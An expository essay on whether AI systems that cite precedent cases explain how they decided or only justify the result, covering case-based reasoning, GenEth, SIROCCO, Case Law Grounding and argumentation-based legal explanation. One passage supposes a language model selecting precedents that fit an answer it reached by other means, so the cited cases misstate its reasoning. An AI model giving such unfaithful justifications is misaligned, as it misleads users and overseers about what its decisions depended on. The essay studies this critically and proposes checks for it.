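# Do explanations that cite precedent cases show how an AI system decided, or only justify the result?

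## Causes, justifications and three ways a decision can relate to a past case

Case-based explanation means explaining a decision by pointing to one or more similar past cases. Lawyers in common-law countries do this when they cite precedent, and some AI systems now do it too. A program that estimates house prices can list similar houses and their sale prices, and a language model can cite an earlier judgment as the basis for its verdict on a new dispute. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) recounts an older medical example from 1999, when Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia but gave no reasons. To explain a prediction, the researchers measured the distance between the pattern of activity that the new patient's data produced inside the network and the pattern for every patient in the training data.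 They then offered the past patient whose pattern was closest as the explanation.

The network did not use that earlier patient's record when it made the prediction. A separate step found the record afterwards, though a doctor who sees the two side by side could easily conclude that the record led to the prediction. However, the network had learned from that record and all the others during training, and the search relied on the network's own internal measure of similarity. Whether the record shows how the system decided, or only makes the result look reasonable, depends on which of these facts one treats as relevant.

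In this field, a case is a stored record of the facts of a past situation and the decision someone made. The decision is the case's label, and the cases a system can draw on or cite are its case base. A case becomes a precedent when someone offers it as a reason to decide a similar new case the same way.

An "explanation" of a decision can be either a causal explanation or a post-hoc justification. A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision, such that changing it could have changed the decision. A post-hoc justification gives reasons found after the decision that support it, whether or not they produced it. Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan out of dislike for the applicant, and then finds a missed payment in the file. The missed payment is a justification, perhaps a good one, but it did not cause the refusal. Research on case-based systems has long made this distinction.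 Keane and Kenny, for example, adopt an older review's contrast between transparency (how the system reached its answer) and justification (why the answer is a good one).

Work on language models also distinguishes causes from justifications, under other names. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source contributive if it influenced the output and corroborative if it supports the output. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the same terms. Checking corroboration requires only the output and the source, so two systems that reach the same answer in different ways can be equally justified in citing the same source.

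Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping two virtues of an explanation apart. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the system's decision depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, faithful or not. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning; a plausible but unfaithful one may then be the worst outcome of all. (The law sometimes demands faithfulness outright, as when US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit that accurately describe the factors they scored.)

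*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct argument for a conclusion is unfaithful if the model reached that conclusion by different reasoning. Likewise, a precedent can be real, closely similar and rightly decided, yet have played no part in the model's decision. This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

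### Three relations

The system may have computed its decision from the case. Case-based reasoning, a long-established branch of AI, works this way. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes it as a cycle of four steps. The program retrieves the stored cases most like the new one, reuses their solution, revises it where it does not fit, and retains whatever may help with later problems. In the simplest version, the program finds the nearest case and copies its label.

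Or the system may have trained on the case. A neural network adjusts its internal weights over many examples and afterwards decides with the weights alone, so an individual case survives only as whatever difference it made to them. The simplest measure of that difference is leave-one-out influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace back to work of 1982 on "case deletion diagnostics". One trains the model with the case and again without it, and subtracts:

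influence of case *i* on new case *t* = (error on *t* after training without *i*) − (error on *t* after training with everything)

A positive result means that case *i* helped. Testing every case in a training set of *n* takes *n* + 1 rounds of training. Modern training also involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can disagree about *t*, and it takes many repetitions to separate the effect of the missing case from that noise.

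The remaining possibility is that the case was looked up after the decision. Keane and Kenny call the usual arrangement a twin system, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a case-based program working on the same data finds similar cases to explain it. They screened 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems of this kind.

A good twin uses information about the network to guide its search for similar cases. In one method, its designers set an input feature to zero, record how far the network's prediction moves, and average this change over the training data. They use the result as that feature's weight when they measure similarity. The retrieved cases then resemble the current case in the features that most affect the network's prediction, to the extent that the weights capture what the network does. A reader can therefore learn something about the network from the retrieved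 cases, although they are not inputs to the decision.

The arrangement can be hard to recognise from outside. Keane and Kenny exclude from their count many systems in which the same two parts run in a different order. In those systems, the network supplies the feature weights and the case-based program then makes the prediction, so the cited case did produce the answer. The relations can also overlap. For example, the pneumonia network had trained on the same patient that the later search found.

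### Two systems that cite the same case

A small example shows how the relations differ. Two numbers describe each request, and the current request is (4,3). The case base contains P at (4,4), labeled "approve", and Q at (6,3), labeled "deny".

System A copies the label of the nearest case. P lies at distance 1 from the request and Q at distance 2, so A approves and shows P. System B approves whenever the request's two numbers sum to 8 or less. Here they are 4 and 3, which sum to 7, so B approves and then searches the case base for the nearest approved case to display, which is P. The two outputs are identical, and P justifies both equally well. As a report of what the decision depended on, the citation is faithful only for A.

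An intervention, a test that changes one thing and checks whether the decision changes, will reveal this, but reading the output will not. If P is deleted, the nearest case to the request is Q, so A switches to denial. B still gets 7 and approves, although it no longer has an approved case to cite.

Testing more requests can also tell A and B apart. At (6,2), B approves because the sum is 8, while A denies because it copies the nearby case Q. But this works only because the case base has so few cases. If it held thousands that all followed B's rule, A would agree with B almost everywhere while still copying nearby cases. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much testing of explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. As A and B show, agreement on a given set of requests can establish little about whether two models reason the same way.

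P's role in the decision also depends on where B's limit came from. If a programmer typed in the 8, P had nothing to do with the decision. But if a training procedure set the limit at the highest total among the approved cases, P alone determined it, because P's total is 8. Deleting P from the case base would still change nothing, because the limit is already in the program. Finding P's influence requires deleting P and training the system again, so a deletion test on a trained system means little unless we know whether the system was retrained after the deletion.

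### When deleting a case changes nothing

Suppose we add a third case, R, at (3,4), with the label "approve". It lies about 1.41 from the request, further than P and nearer than Q, so System A still copies P. If we delete P, A copies R and still approves. The test that earlier distinguished A from B now gives the same result for both, although A used P and B did not.

| Cases in the case base | System A | System B |
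|---|---|---|
| P (approve), Q (deny) | approves | approves |
| Q only | denies | approves |
| P, Q and R (approve) | approves | approves |
| Q and R | approves | approves |
| P with its label changed to "deny", Q and R | denies | approves |

The deletion test rests on the counterfactual theory of causation, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes from David Lewis. On this theory, one event causally depends on another if it would have happened with the other but not without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so by this test neither rock mattered. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for the effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, it is called pre-emption.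 Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

A with P and R is strictly an example of pre-emption, with R as the backup. Overdetermination in the looser sense, where a cause contributes to an effect that would have happened without it, occurs if A takes a majority vote of the three nearest cases and the case base gains another approved case at (5,3). All three votes are then to approve. If any one of those cases is removed, Q joins the vote, but the other two still form a majority. With either method, if deleting a case changes the decision, the system depended on that case, but an unchanged decision does not show that the system ignored it.

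The problem also arises outside toy examples. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit score that applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse for an applicant, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so when the factors are tested one at a time, neither appears to cause the penalty.

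Redundancy is probably normal in trained systems, since large data sets contain many near-duplicates. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that removing one point from a cluster may barely change a model even when removing the whole cluster would change it noticeably. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves an extreme version for data that fall into kinds, where a model handles a kind correctly as soon as it has one example of it. Once every kind has at least two examples, every case has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero, even though the model learned everything from those cases.

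Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a given prediction by a simple text classifier. For film reviews, with word counts as the input, the search succeeded for 78 per cent of test reviews, and the sets it found held 151 examples on average. But removing a single example can be enough. The classifier had marked one favourable review as negative, and removing one unfavourable training review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have reversed that prediction.

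The obvious repair is to delete cases in groups. Deleting P and R together makes A deny, while B still approves. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added case, so nobody can try them all in a large case base. Mueller suggests a greedy search instead.

Another repair is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the cases one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In the proof about redundant data, it gives each case a value of ρ/*m*, where *m* is the number of cases of its kind and ρ is the error that results when all cases of that kind are missing. Applied to A, with Q already in place, it gives P and R one half each. This restores some credit to P, but it gives R the same amount even though A never copied R. The Shapley value measures how much support the case base offers for a decision, not which case the program used.

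The last row of the table shows a sharper test for A. If P stays in place but its label is changed to "deny", A denies, because it copies P's label. Changing only R's label has no effect. The test therefore identifies P as the case A used, even with a backup in place. The result is this clear because A reads labels when it decides. A system that only trained on P would have to be retrained after the change, and redundancy could hide the effect again.

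Swapping one precedent for another has its own problem, since two different precedents can properly lead to the same result. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) swaps the legal authorities given to language models, and it therefore gives most weight to cases chosen so that the two authorities lead to different correct answers.

All these tests are proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common proxies can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One proxy removes what the explanation names and checks whether the model's score drops. Another keeps only what the explanation names and checks whether the score holds. With R in the case base, P fails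 the first kind of test and passes the second. B would also pass the second kind, because it approves this request whatever the case base contains.

There are three competing views on the value of citing a past case. The first is that the citation makes a system transparent, provided the system computed its decision from cases, as A does. The second is that a sound precedent justifies a decision regardless of how it was produced. This view rests on the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, which *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) gives as the main idea behind explanation by example. The third and most skeptical view is that systems, especially language models, reach an answer by other means and then attach a precedent that fits.

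## The view that citing a case is transparent when the decision was computed from cases

The first view is easiest to defend for a system small enough to check by hand, such as GenEth. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed it to turn ethicists' judgements about particular dilemmas into a rule that a machine can follow. They explain in *GenEth* (2014) that anyone can find the clause of the rule that selected an action, trace it to the cases it came from, and offer those cases as justification.

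*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) builds a general design on this idea, called the case-supported principle-based paradigm. A machine ranks its possible actions by a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree, carries out one of the best, and ranks them again as circumstances change. Anderson and Anderson write that the cases justify an action "by analogy". In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, which applies the design to healthcare robots, they also write that the cases can "provide a trace to its origin", meaning the origin of the system's behaviour. This second claim is much stronger, because a trace to the origin explains what caused the behaviour, while an analogy only justifies it. The view that citing cases makes a system transparent depends on the stronger claim.

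### How GenEth turns cases into a principle

A dilemma in GenEth is a choice between two actions. In the main example, a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated control can either take over or leave the driver in control.

A feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for someone's autonomy. An integer records how strongly the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature gives rise to a duty, either to maximise it or to minimise it, and a second integer records how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. The second integer equals the first if the duty is to maximise the feature, and has the opposite sign if the duty is to minimise it. GenEth represents an action only as a tuple, the list of its duty values. The driving example has five duties, always in the same order: to prevent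 collisions, keep the car in its lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

To make a case, GenEth subtracts the duty values of the worse action from those of the better one. In one case, the driver keeps weaving in and out of lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicists hold that the car should take control. The values for taking control come first, and those for leaving the driver in control come second:

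(1, 1, −1, 0, 0) − (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, −2, 0, 0)

The right action is two steps better at keeping the lane and two steps worse at respecting the driver's autonomy. The order of subtraction records which action the ethicists preferred, so the case needs no separate label. Subtracting the other way round gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), which GenEth uses as a negative case, an example of a wrong preference.

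A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum for one or more of the differences (written Δ):

action *a* is preferable to action *b* if (Δduty 1 ≥ minimum, and Δduty 2 ≥ minimum, and so on), or if the differences satisfy another such clause

GenEth learns the minimums by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It starts with every minimum as low as possible, so the principle accepts every case and every reversed case, and no action counts as better than any other. It then raises the minimums until the principle accepts no reversed case. If this also excludes a genuine case, GenEth adds a clause for that case and raises its minimums in the same way. It stops when the principle accepts all the genuine cases and none of the reversed ones.

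### Assisted driving, one case at a time

The driving example has six cases. Each number in the table is the preferred action's duty value minus the other action's.

| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
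| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Driver brakes for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver goes far above the speed limit without excuse | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Driver has not braked for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose GenEth has learned from Case 1 alone. Case 1 differs from its reverse only in autonomy, so a single minimum is enough:

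autonomy ≥ −1

Now a driver starts weaving across an empty road, a situation with the same values as Case 2. Taking control scores −2 on autonomy and fails the test, while leaving the driver in control scores 2 and passes. The car therefore does not take control, although the ethicists want it to.

When the ethicist enters Case 2, the existing clause turns out to be too generous, because it accepts the reverse of Case 2. GenEth adds a minimum for lane-keeping to shut that out, and then needs a new clause to let Case 2 itself in:

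(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

Taking control from the weaving driver scores 2 on lane-keeping, which satisfies the new clause, while leaving the driver in control scores −2, which satisfies neither clause. Adding Case 2 is the only change, and it has reversed the verdict. If the car now takes over and cites Case 2, the citation is faithful, since a car that had learned without Case 2 would have left the driver in control, as a reader can confirm by hand.

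But the car does not consult Case 2 while it is on the road. As with System B when a training procedure had set its limit, erasing the case changes nothing until the system is retrained. A GenEth decision is therefore computed from cases only indirectly, through what the system learned from them. Unlike most trained systems, GenEth learns a short, readable result and is easy to retrain. Users can add, edit and delete cases through the interface, and a full leave-one-out test of six cases takes only seven rounds of learning. Readability was one reason for choosing this method. Anderson and Anderson considered support vector machines, a statistical method that can also handle duties that interact, but rejected them because the resulting models provide almost no explanation.

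### A case that fits the clause but did not shape it

The trace can mislead in Case 3. The case's values already satisfy the clause on lane-keeping and autonomy, and its reverse satisfies neither clause, so GenEth does not change the principle. Entering the case adds duties on speed and imminent harm to the program's vocabulary, but no clause uses them yet.

The interface nevertheless draws a graph that links each case to the clause it satisfies. Here, the graph would link Case 3 to the same clause as Case 1. Suppose the car then leaves another hospital-bound driver in control and displays Case 3 as its precedent. Case 3 matches the facts as closely as any precedent could, and the clause that selected the action covers Case 3, but the car would have done the same if nobody had ever entered that case. The link shows that the case agrees with the clause, but a reader could easily think the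 clause came from the case.

With all six cases, GenEth arrives at five clauses:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Case 3 now makes a difference by adding a condition on harm to the speeding clause, which exists because of Case 5. None of the other five cases requires that condition. Without it, the speeding clause would read simply "speed ≥ 1" and favour taking control from the driver on the way to hospital. The clause "harm ≥ 1" would favour leaving the driver alone, so the principle would give no answer. The graph, however, links Case 3 only to "harm ≥ 1", because that is the only clause it satisfies, and Case 6 would require that clause anyway. Citing Case 3 for the hospital run is therefore right after all, but the link in the graph gives the wrong reason.

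The last clause depends even more on several cases together. Only Case 1 satisfies it, but Case 1 accounts for only one of its four minimums, the one on autonomy. The minimum on lane-keeping excludes the reverse of Case 2, the one on speed excludes the reverse of Case 5, and the one on harm excludes the reverses of Cases 4 and 6. A car that cites Case 1 under this clause names the case that most resembles the situation but omits the other four, which lawyers would want to know about because they determine when Case 1 no longer applies.

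Anyone can work this out from the published values, as above, and GenEth could in principle store the reversed case that forced each minimum. These examples don't refute the view that citing a case is transparent when the decision was computed from cases, but a link between a case and a clause is not enough to support it. That support has to come from relearning or from a fuller record of the learning.

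### What lies behind the numbers

The trace also starts from values that people supplied. In Case 6, where the car is about to hit a person, the difference in harm between the two actions is 2. In Case 4, with the bale of hay and the vehicle behind, the difference is 4. Perhaps the ethicist was thinking of the people in both vehicles, but the case does not record the reason. Case 6 also has a value of 0 for preventing collisions, whichever action the car takes, which looks odd unless the reader knows that Anderson and Anderson use "collisions" to mean damage to vehicles.

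Small choices like this can change the principle. Case 4 is the only one of the six in which the two actions differ on collisions, with −1 for taking control and −2 for leaving the driver in control. If the ethicist had entered −1 for both, the harm clause would have covered Case 4 and the principle would have had no clause on collisions.

In use, a machine also needs duty values for its current situation, which it may compute, sense or ask a user for. Anderson and Anderson tried the design on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which reminded patients to take their medication. An overseer told the robot when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to occur, how much benefit the drug could bring and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. The robot then adjusted its duty values as the hours passed. If the overseer underestimated the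 harm, the robot would wait too long, but the trace from its decision to the clause and the cases would still show no error.

GenEth stores each case's features, their degrees and the preferred action, but not the ethicists' reasons for preferring it. If two cases have identical values and opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist must either withdraw a verdict or distinguish the cases by adding a feature or allowing a wider range of degrees. This is a strength, because it brings out distinctions that the experts had left unstated. But it happens only when verdicts conflict, so two ethicists who agree on a case for different reasons leave the same record.

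Anderson and Anderson accept this starting point openly. They use only cases on which ethicists agree, and they hold that machines should not decide anything on which ethicists disagree. Their ethical theory comes from W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 of prima facie duties, duties that bind unless another duty overrides them. Defenders of that theory offered no rule for settling conflicts between duties, and held that in particular cases it is intuitively obvious which should prevail. GenEth generalises from such intuitions but does not explain them. (The authors' main evaluation, an Ethical Turing Test that compares the program's verdicts with those of ethicists, measures agreement and leaves the trace unexamined.)

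These gaps do not defeat the view, because it concerns only how the system got from its inputs and past cases to a decision, not why the decision was right. GenEth's record of that step is complete. A person who disagrees with the car can find out whether they disagree with a duty value, a past verdict or the generalisation from several verdicts. Few systems that cite cases allow this. Prototype networks, which classify images by comparing them with pieces of training images, aim at something similar with far larger models.

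### SIROCCO retrieves cases and leaves the verdict to people

Another line of work in machine ethics avoids the problem by producing no decision. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) describes SIROCCO, a program for professional engineering ethics that retrieves principles and past cases that may be relevant to a new case. Anderson and Anderson note that it does so "without making judgments".

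GenEth's designers think a list of duties and minimums can state a principle, but McLaren thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to define a principle so that one can deduce what it requires. In his view, the wording is too abstract to settle how it applies to concrete facts. Experts can still link a principle to particular facts when they write up a decision. A collection of such links defines the principle by its instances, which is what "extensionally" means in the title. SIROCCO uses the links to predict which principles and cases will be relevant to a new problem. It outperformed both a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text.

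SIROCCO reaches no verdict, so its list of cases cannot misreport how it reached one. Faithfulness is instead a question about the people who read the list and then decide, and about the experts whose write-ups supplied the links between principles and facts. McLaren says the experts make these links when they "rationalize their conclusions", which could mean that the principles guided them or that they thought of the principles afterwards.

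In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) use a language model to build a successor to SIROCCO for professional ethics committees. The model extracts nine kinds of component from the text of a case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and formal definitions limit what it may enter for each kind. A person reviews the entries at every stage. For a published case about an engineer's use of AI, the process yielded 134 entries and a comparison with 23 similar precedents. ProEthica also records where each entry came from, so a committee can check it against the source.

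Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports that retrieval based on these components did better than retrieval based on text similarity at finding the precedents that expert boards had cited. This is good evidence that ProEthica finds what a board would cite, but weaker evidence about what leads a board to its decision, because the test measures success by the citations in the published opinion. A program that recovered those precedents perfectly would score just as well if the board had decided first and added them later.

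### Past decisions in a language model's context

The current form of the view does not use numerical duty values. Developers put past decisions into a language model's context, the text it processes before answering, and rely on the model to identify which ones bear on the new case. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested such a method on two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a Reddit comment. The other was to rate, from 1 to 5, how toxic a social media post would seem to a particular group of people.

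A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the 15 past cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. The language model then judges each retrieved case separately, with no memory of its other answers. It receives the new case together with the past case and its decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". The program adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases, and breaks a tie by using the decision of the closest tied case. If the model finds no relevant cases, the program adopts the decision of the closest retrieved case, as System A does.

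Chen and Zhang compared decisions based on cases with those the same model made when prompted with written rules instead. In four of the five groups they studied, the decisions based on cases matched the group's actual decisions more often, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. They also argue that listing the precedents behind each decision makes the reasoning easier to audit.

This view is correct about the final count. The selected precedents are the votes, and if enough of them had gone the other way, the decision would have too. The count is as open to inspection as anything in GenEth.

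The list of cited precedents may not show how the model selected them. When the model judges whether a past comment is relevant, its prompt includes what the moderator decided about that comment. If the model already leans towards removing the new comment, it could mark past removals as relevant and past approvals as irrelevant. The count would then confirm an answer that the model had reached without the precedents, and the published list would look the same as if the model had compared the facts impartially. The human version of the task almost encourages this, because it defines a precedent partly as a case that falls on the same side of the line as the new one, and applying that definition requires some idea of which side the new case is on.

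High accuracy does not rule out this possibility. Chen and Zhang calculated how well a perfect selector could do and found that the more cases were retrieved, the more often at least one had the correct decision. A model that had already computed the right answer could therefore easily find a precedent for it. A direct check would be to hide or swap the past decisions during selection and see whether the model still picks the same cases.

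The results from human participants are some evidence that people's decisions can differ from what the precedents they select would support. Participants marked which of the retrieved cases applied, then gave their own decision, which did not have to follow those cases. In four groups, the count of marked cases was significantly more accurate than decisions made with written rules, while the participants' own decisions were not. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, the participants' own decisions were 20 points more accurate than the rules, while the count brought no significant gain. So at least some participants marked a set of cases that pointed one way and then decided another. If they had cited those cases in support of their own decisions, the citations would have misstated what the decisions were based on. Chen and Zhang did not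 run this comparison with the language model because the precedents would not all fit in its context. The arrangement most like ordinary legal citation, in which a single reader considers all the precedents and then gives a verdict, therefore remains untested.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues more broadly for guiding AI systems by cases. The essay, which dates largely from 2024, compares this approach with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. A model told to be "just" or "fair" applies whatever those words came to mean in its training data, and it is hard to foresee what they will mean in an unfamiliar situation. Also giving the model examples of just and fair decisions clarifies the words, so in theory its decisions should be more predictable, particularly to the people who chose the examples.

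Caputo acknowledges that nothing in the current approach identifies which similarities between cases a model will extrapolate from. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, a point the essay takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Experts can suggest the dimensions that ought to matter, such as a user's age, and a language model can then write variants of a case in which only the age changes. But nobody can be sure that a model given those variants will treat age as the experts do. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the approach to train or align a language model.

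After Case 2, anyone can read in GenEth's principle that lane-keeping made the difference, and by how much. A language model that cites a precedent may also state a similarity, but that statement is more output from the same model and needs checking as much as the citation does. One check would be to change only the feature the model named. If the model's stated reason for following a precedent is that both users were minors, then making the new user an adult should change the decision or at least the precedent it cites, while changing the user's home town should change neither.

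A further difference may be the hardest to overcome. GenEth starts with a principle that ranks no action above any other, so all its later preferences must come from its cases. A language model has already learned many opinions in training before it receives any precedents. Caputo grants that a model guided by cases still draws on its existing understanding of justice and fairness. To claim that such a model's decisions come from its cases, its developers would need the equivalent of the run with Case 1 alone: evidence that the decision changes when they remove the cited precedent or reverse its label. Researchers have begun to run such experiments.

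## The view that a sound precedent justifies a decision whatever produced it

Many researchers in AI and law don't need such experiments, because they want an explanation to show whether past cases support the decision. Anyone can check that without knowing how the system reached it. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) describe a method that explains the output of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs, here into two classes) without looking inside it. They write that the method "does not explain how a learned model reached a decision". It shows which assumptions a person has to accept for earlier cases to justify the decision.

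The motive for this view is partly practical, since a company may keep its classifier secret, or the classifier may be so complex that a user would learn nothing from access to it. The rest of the motive comes from law. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, point to a long tradition of "normative explanation" in AI and law, which exists because legal decisions need justification. Judges must give good reasons in a judgment, whatever their private motives.

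Van Woerkom (2024) reports in *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* that supporters also find explanations by example natural, because people are used to analogies and the examples are real evidence. In the full paper behind that summary, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues write that the theory of precedent can help analyse how machine learning systems draw on their training data, "or should draw on them". To justify a decision, the analysis only needs to cover how a system should draw on the data.

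### When a precedent forces the outcome

If any similar case counted as a sound precedent, the view would be empty. Most of this work therefore starts from a theory that the philosopher John Horty published in 2011. It describes a case by the factors that favour one side, the factors that favour the other, and the side that won. In the simplest version, the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if two conditions hold:

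- the new case has at least the factors that favoured the winner in the precedent
- the new case has no factors against the winner that were absent from the precedent

This is reasoning *a fortiori*: if that side won then, it should win all the more now.

The standard example comes from US trade secrets law, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing a secret. The first two rows of the table are precedents and the last two are new disputes.

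| Dispute | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception case | defendant deceived the plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | information available elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | plaintiff won |
| Bribery case | defendant bribed an employee | information available elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | defendant won |
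| Dispute X | defendant deceived the plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | information available elsewhere | forced for the plaintiff |
| Dispute Y | defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | product open to reverse engineering; plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | open |

Dispute X has both factors that helped the plaintiff in the deception case and only one of the two that hurt them. A court that decided X for the defendant would contradict the earlier decision.

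The deception case does not force a win for the plaintiff in Dispute Y, because Y involved no deception and adds the possibility of reverse engineering. The bribery case does not force a win for the defendant, because the information in Y was not available elsewhere and this plaintiff had taken security measures. A court can therefore decide Y either way without contradicting either precedent.

Horty's other version, the reason model, also uses the reasons that judges state. Suppose the judge in the deception case wrote that the deception was enough. Deception alone then outweighs availability and disclosure together, so a deceived plaintiff who took no security measures would also have to win. Under the result model, the precedent would not settle that dispute. Prakken and Ratsma use the result model, which suits training data because labels seldom come with reasons.

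Many features have more than two possible values. Lawyers in this field call these dimensions, and the theory covers them too. If a plaintiff who told 20 outsiders won, one who told 10 has a stronger claim on that point. A precedent then forces the outcome if the new case is at least as favourable, on every dimension, to the side that won the precedent.

### How the program defends a decision

Prakken and Ratsma treat the classifier's training data as a case base and its output as a decision in a new case. Suppose a classifier has decided Dispute Y for the plaintiff. The program stages an argument between a proponent, who defends that outcome, and an opponent:

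1. The proponent cites a precedent with the same outcome, here the deception case. It must be a "best" precedent, which means that no other precedent with that outcome has only some of its relevant differences from Y. A difference is relevant only if it makes the outcome harder to defend.
2. The opponent can object that Y involves no deception, object that the product in Y was open to reverse engineering, or cite the bribery case as a counterexample.
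3. The proponent downplays the differences. Bribery can stand in for deception, since both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Reverse engineering can stand in for availability elsewhere, which did not save the defendant in the deception case.
4. To answer the counterexample, the proponent makes these replacements in the deception case itself. The altered case has exactly the factors of Y and a win for the plaintiff, so it would force the outcome if it were a real precedent.

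The opponent has no moves left, and the program presents the whole tree of objections and replies as its explanation. The tree is more than a list of similar cases, and the counterexample is an important part of it. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* holds that an explanation should ideally explain why one outcome was reached rather than another, and notes that lawyers use precedents with the opposite outcome to do this.

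Prakken and Ratsma call their model "top-level" because it leaves open which factors can replace or offset which others, so the replies in step 3 need support from outside the model. An expert could supply a hierarchy that groups bribery and deception together, or a ranking of values such as honesty over competition. Without such additions, the program accepts any reply, including an empty one that declares a difference unimportant.

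Prakken and Ratsma prove that, when empty replies are available, the proponent can always win if some precedent has the right outcome and shares at least one factor favouring that outcome. Winning therefore reveals almost nothing about the decision, and the useful information is what the proponent had to assume. If a precedent forces the classifier's decision and none forces the opposite, the proponent assumes nothing. If the precedents leave the outcome open, the tree lists the assumptions. If they force only the opposite outcome, the user learns that accepting the decision would make the case base inconsistent.

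The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this type of explanation, at least where the stakes are high. She argues that a second, simpler model would make the classifier redundant if it were as good, and may distract users from correct predictions if it is worse. She recommends using interpretable models from the start. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their program makes no competing predictions and only gives arguments for the classifier's. This meets the objection, but it also means that the program's conclusion can never differ from the classifier's.

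### Trying it on mushrooms, customers and students

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets: 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, edible or poisonous; 7,032 customers of a telephone company, who stayed or left; and 500 applicants to master's programmes, admitted or refused. They used correlations to decide which outcome each feature favoured. They then treated each case in turn as the new case, with all the others as possible precedents.

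| | Mushrooms | Customers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases whose recorded outcome some precedent forces | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Cases whose opposite outcome some precedent forces | 1.2% | 51.6% | 20.2% |

Most decisions need no assumptions (second row), but this can mean little, because for about half of the customers the data also contained a precedent that forced the opposite outcome (third row). Prakken and Ratsma give an example from the admissions data. One earlier applicant had been admitted with scores no better than the new applicant's on any measure, and another had been refused with better scores on every measure. By the a fortiori rule, the new applicant had to be both admitted and refused.

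A few odd cases cause most of the inconsistency. Removing 11 per cent of the customers, or 3 per cent of the applicants, would make the respective dataset consistent. A larger case base also tends to be less consistent, because it offers more chances of finding a precedent for either side. In a sample of 500 customers, only 16 per cent of cases had a precedent that forced the opposite outcome.

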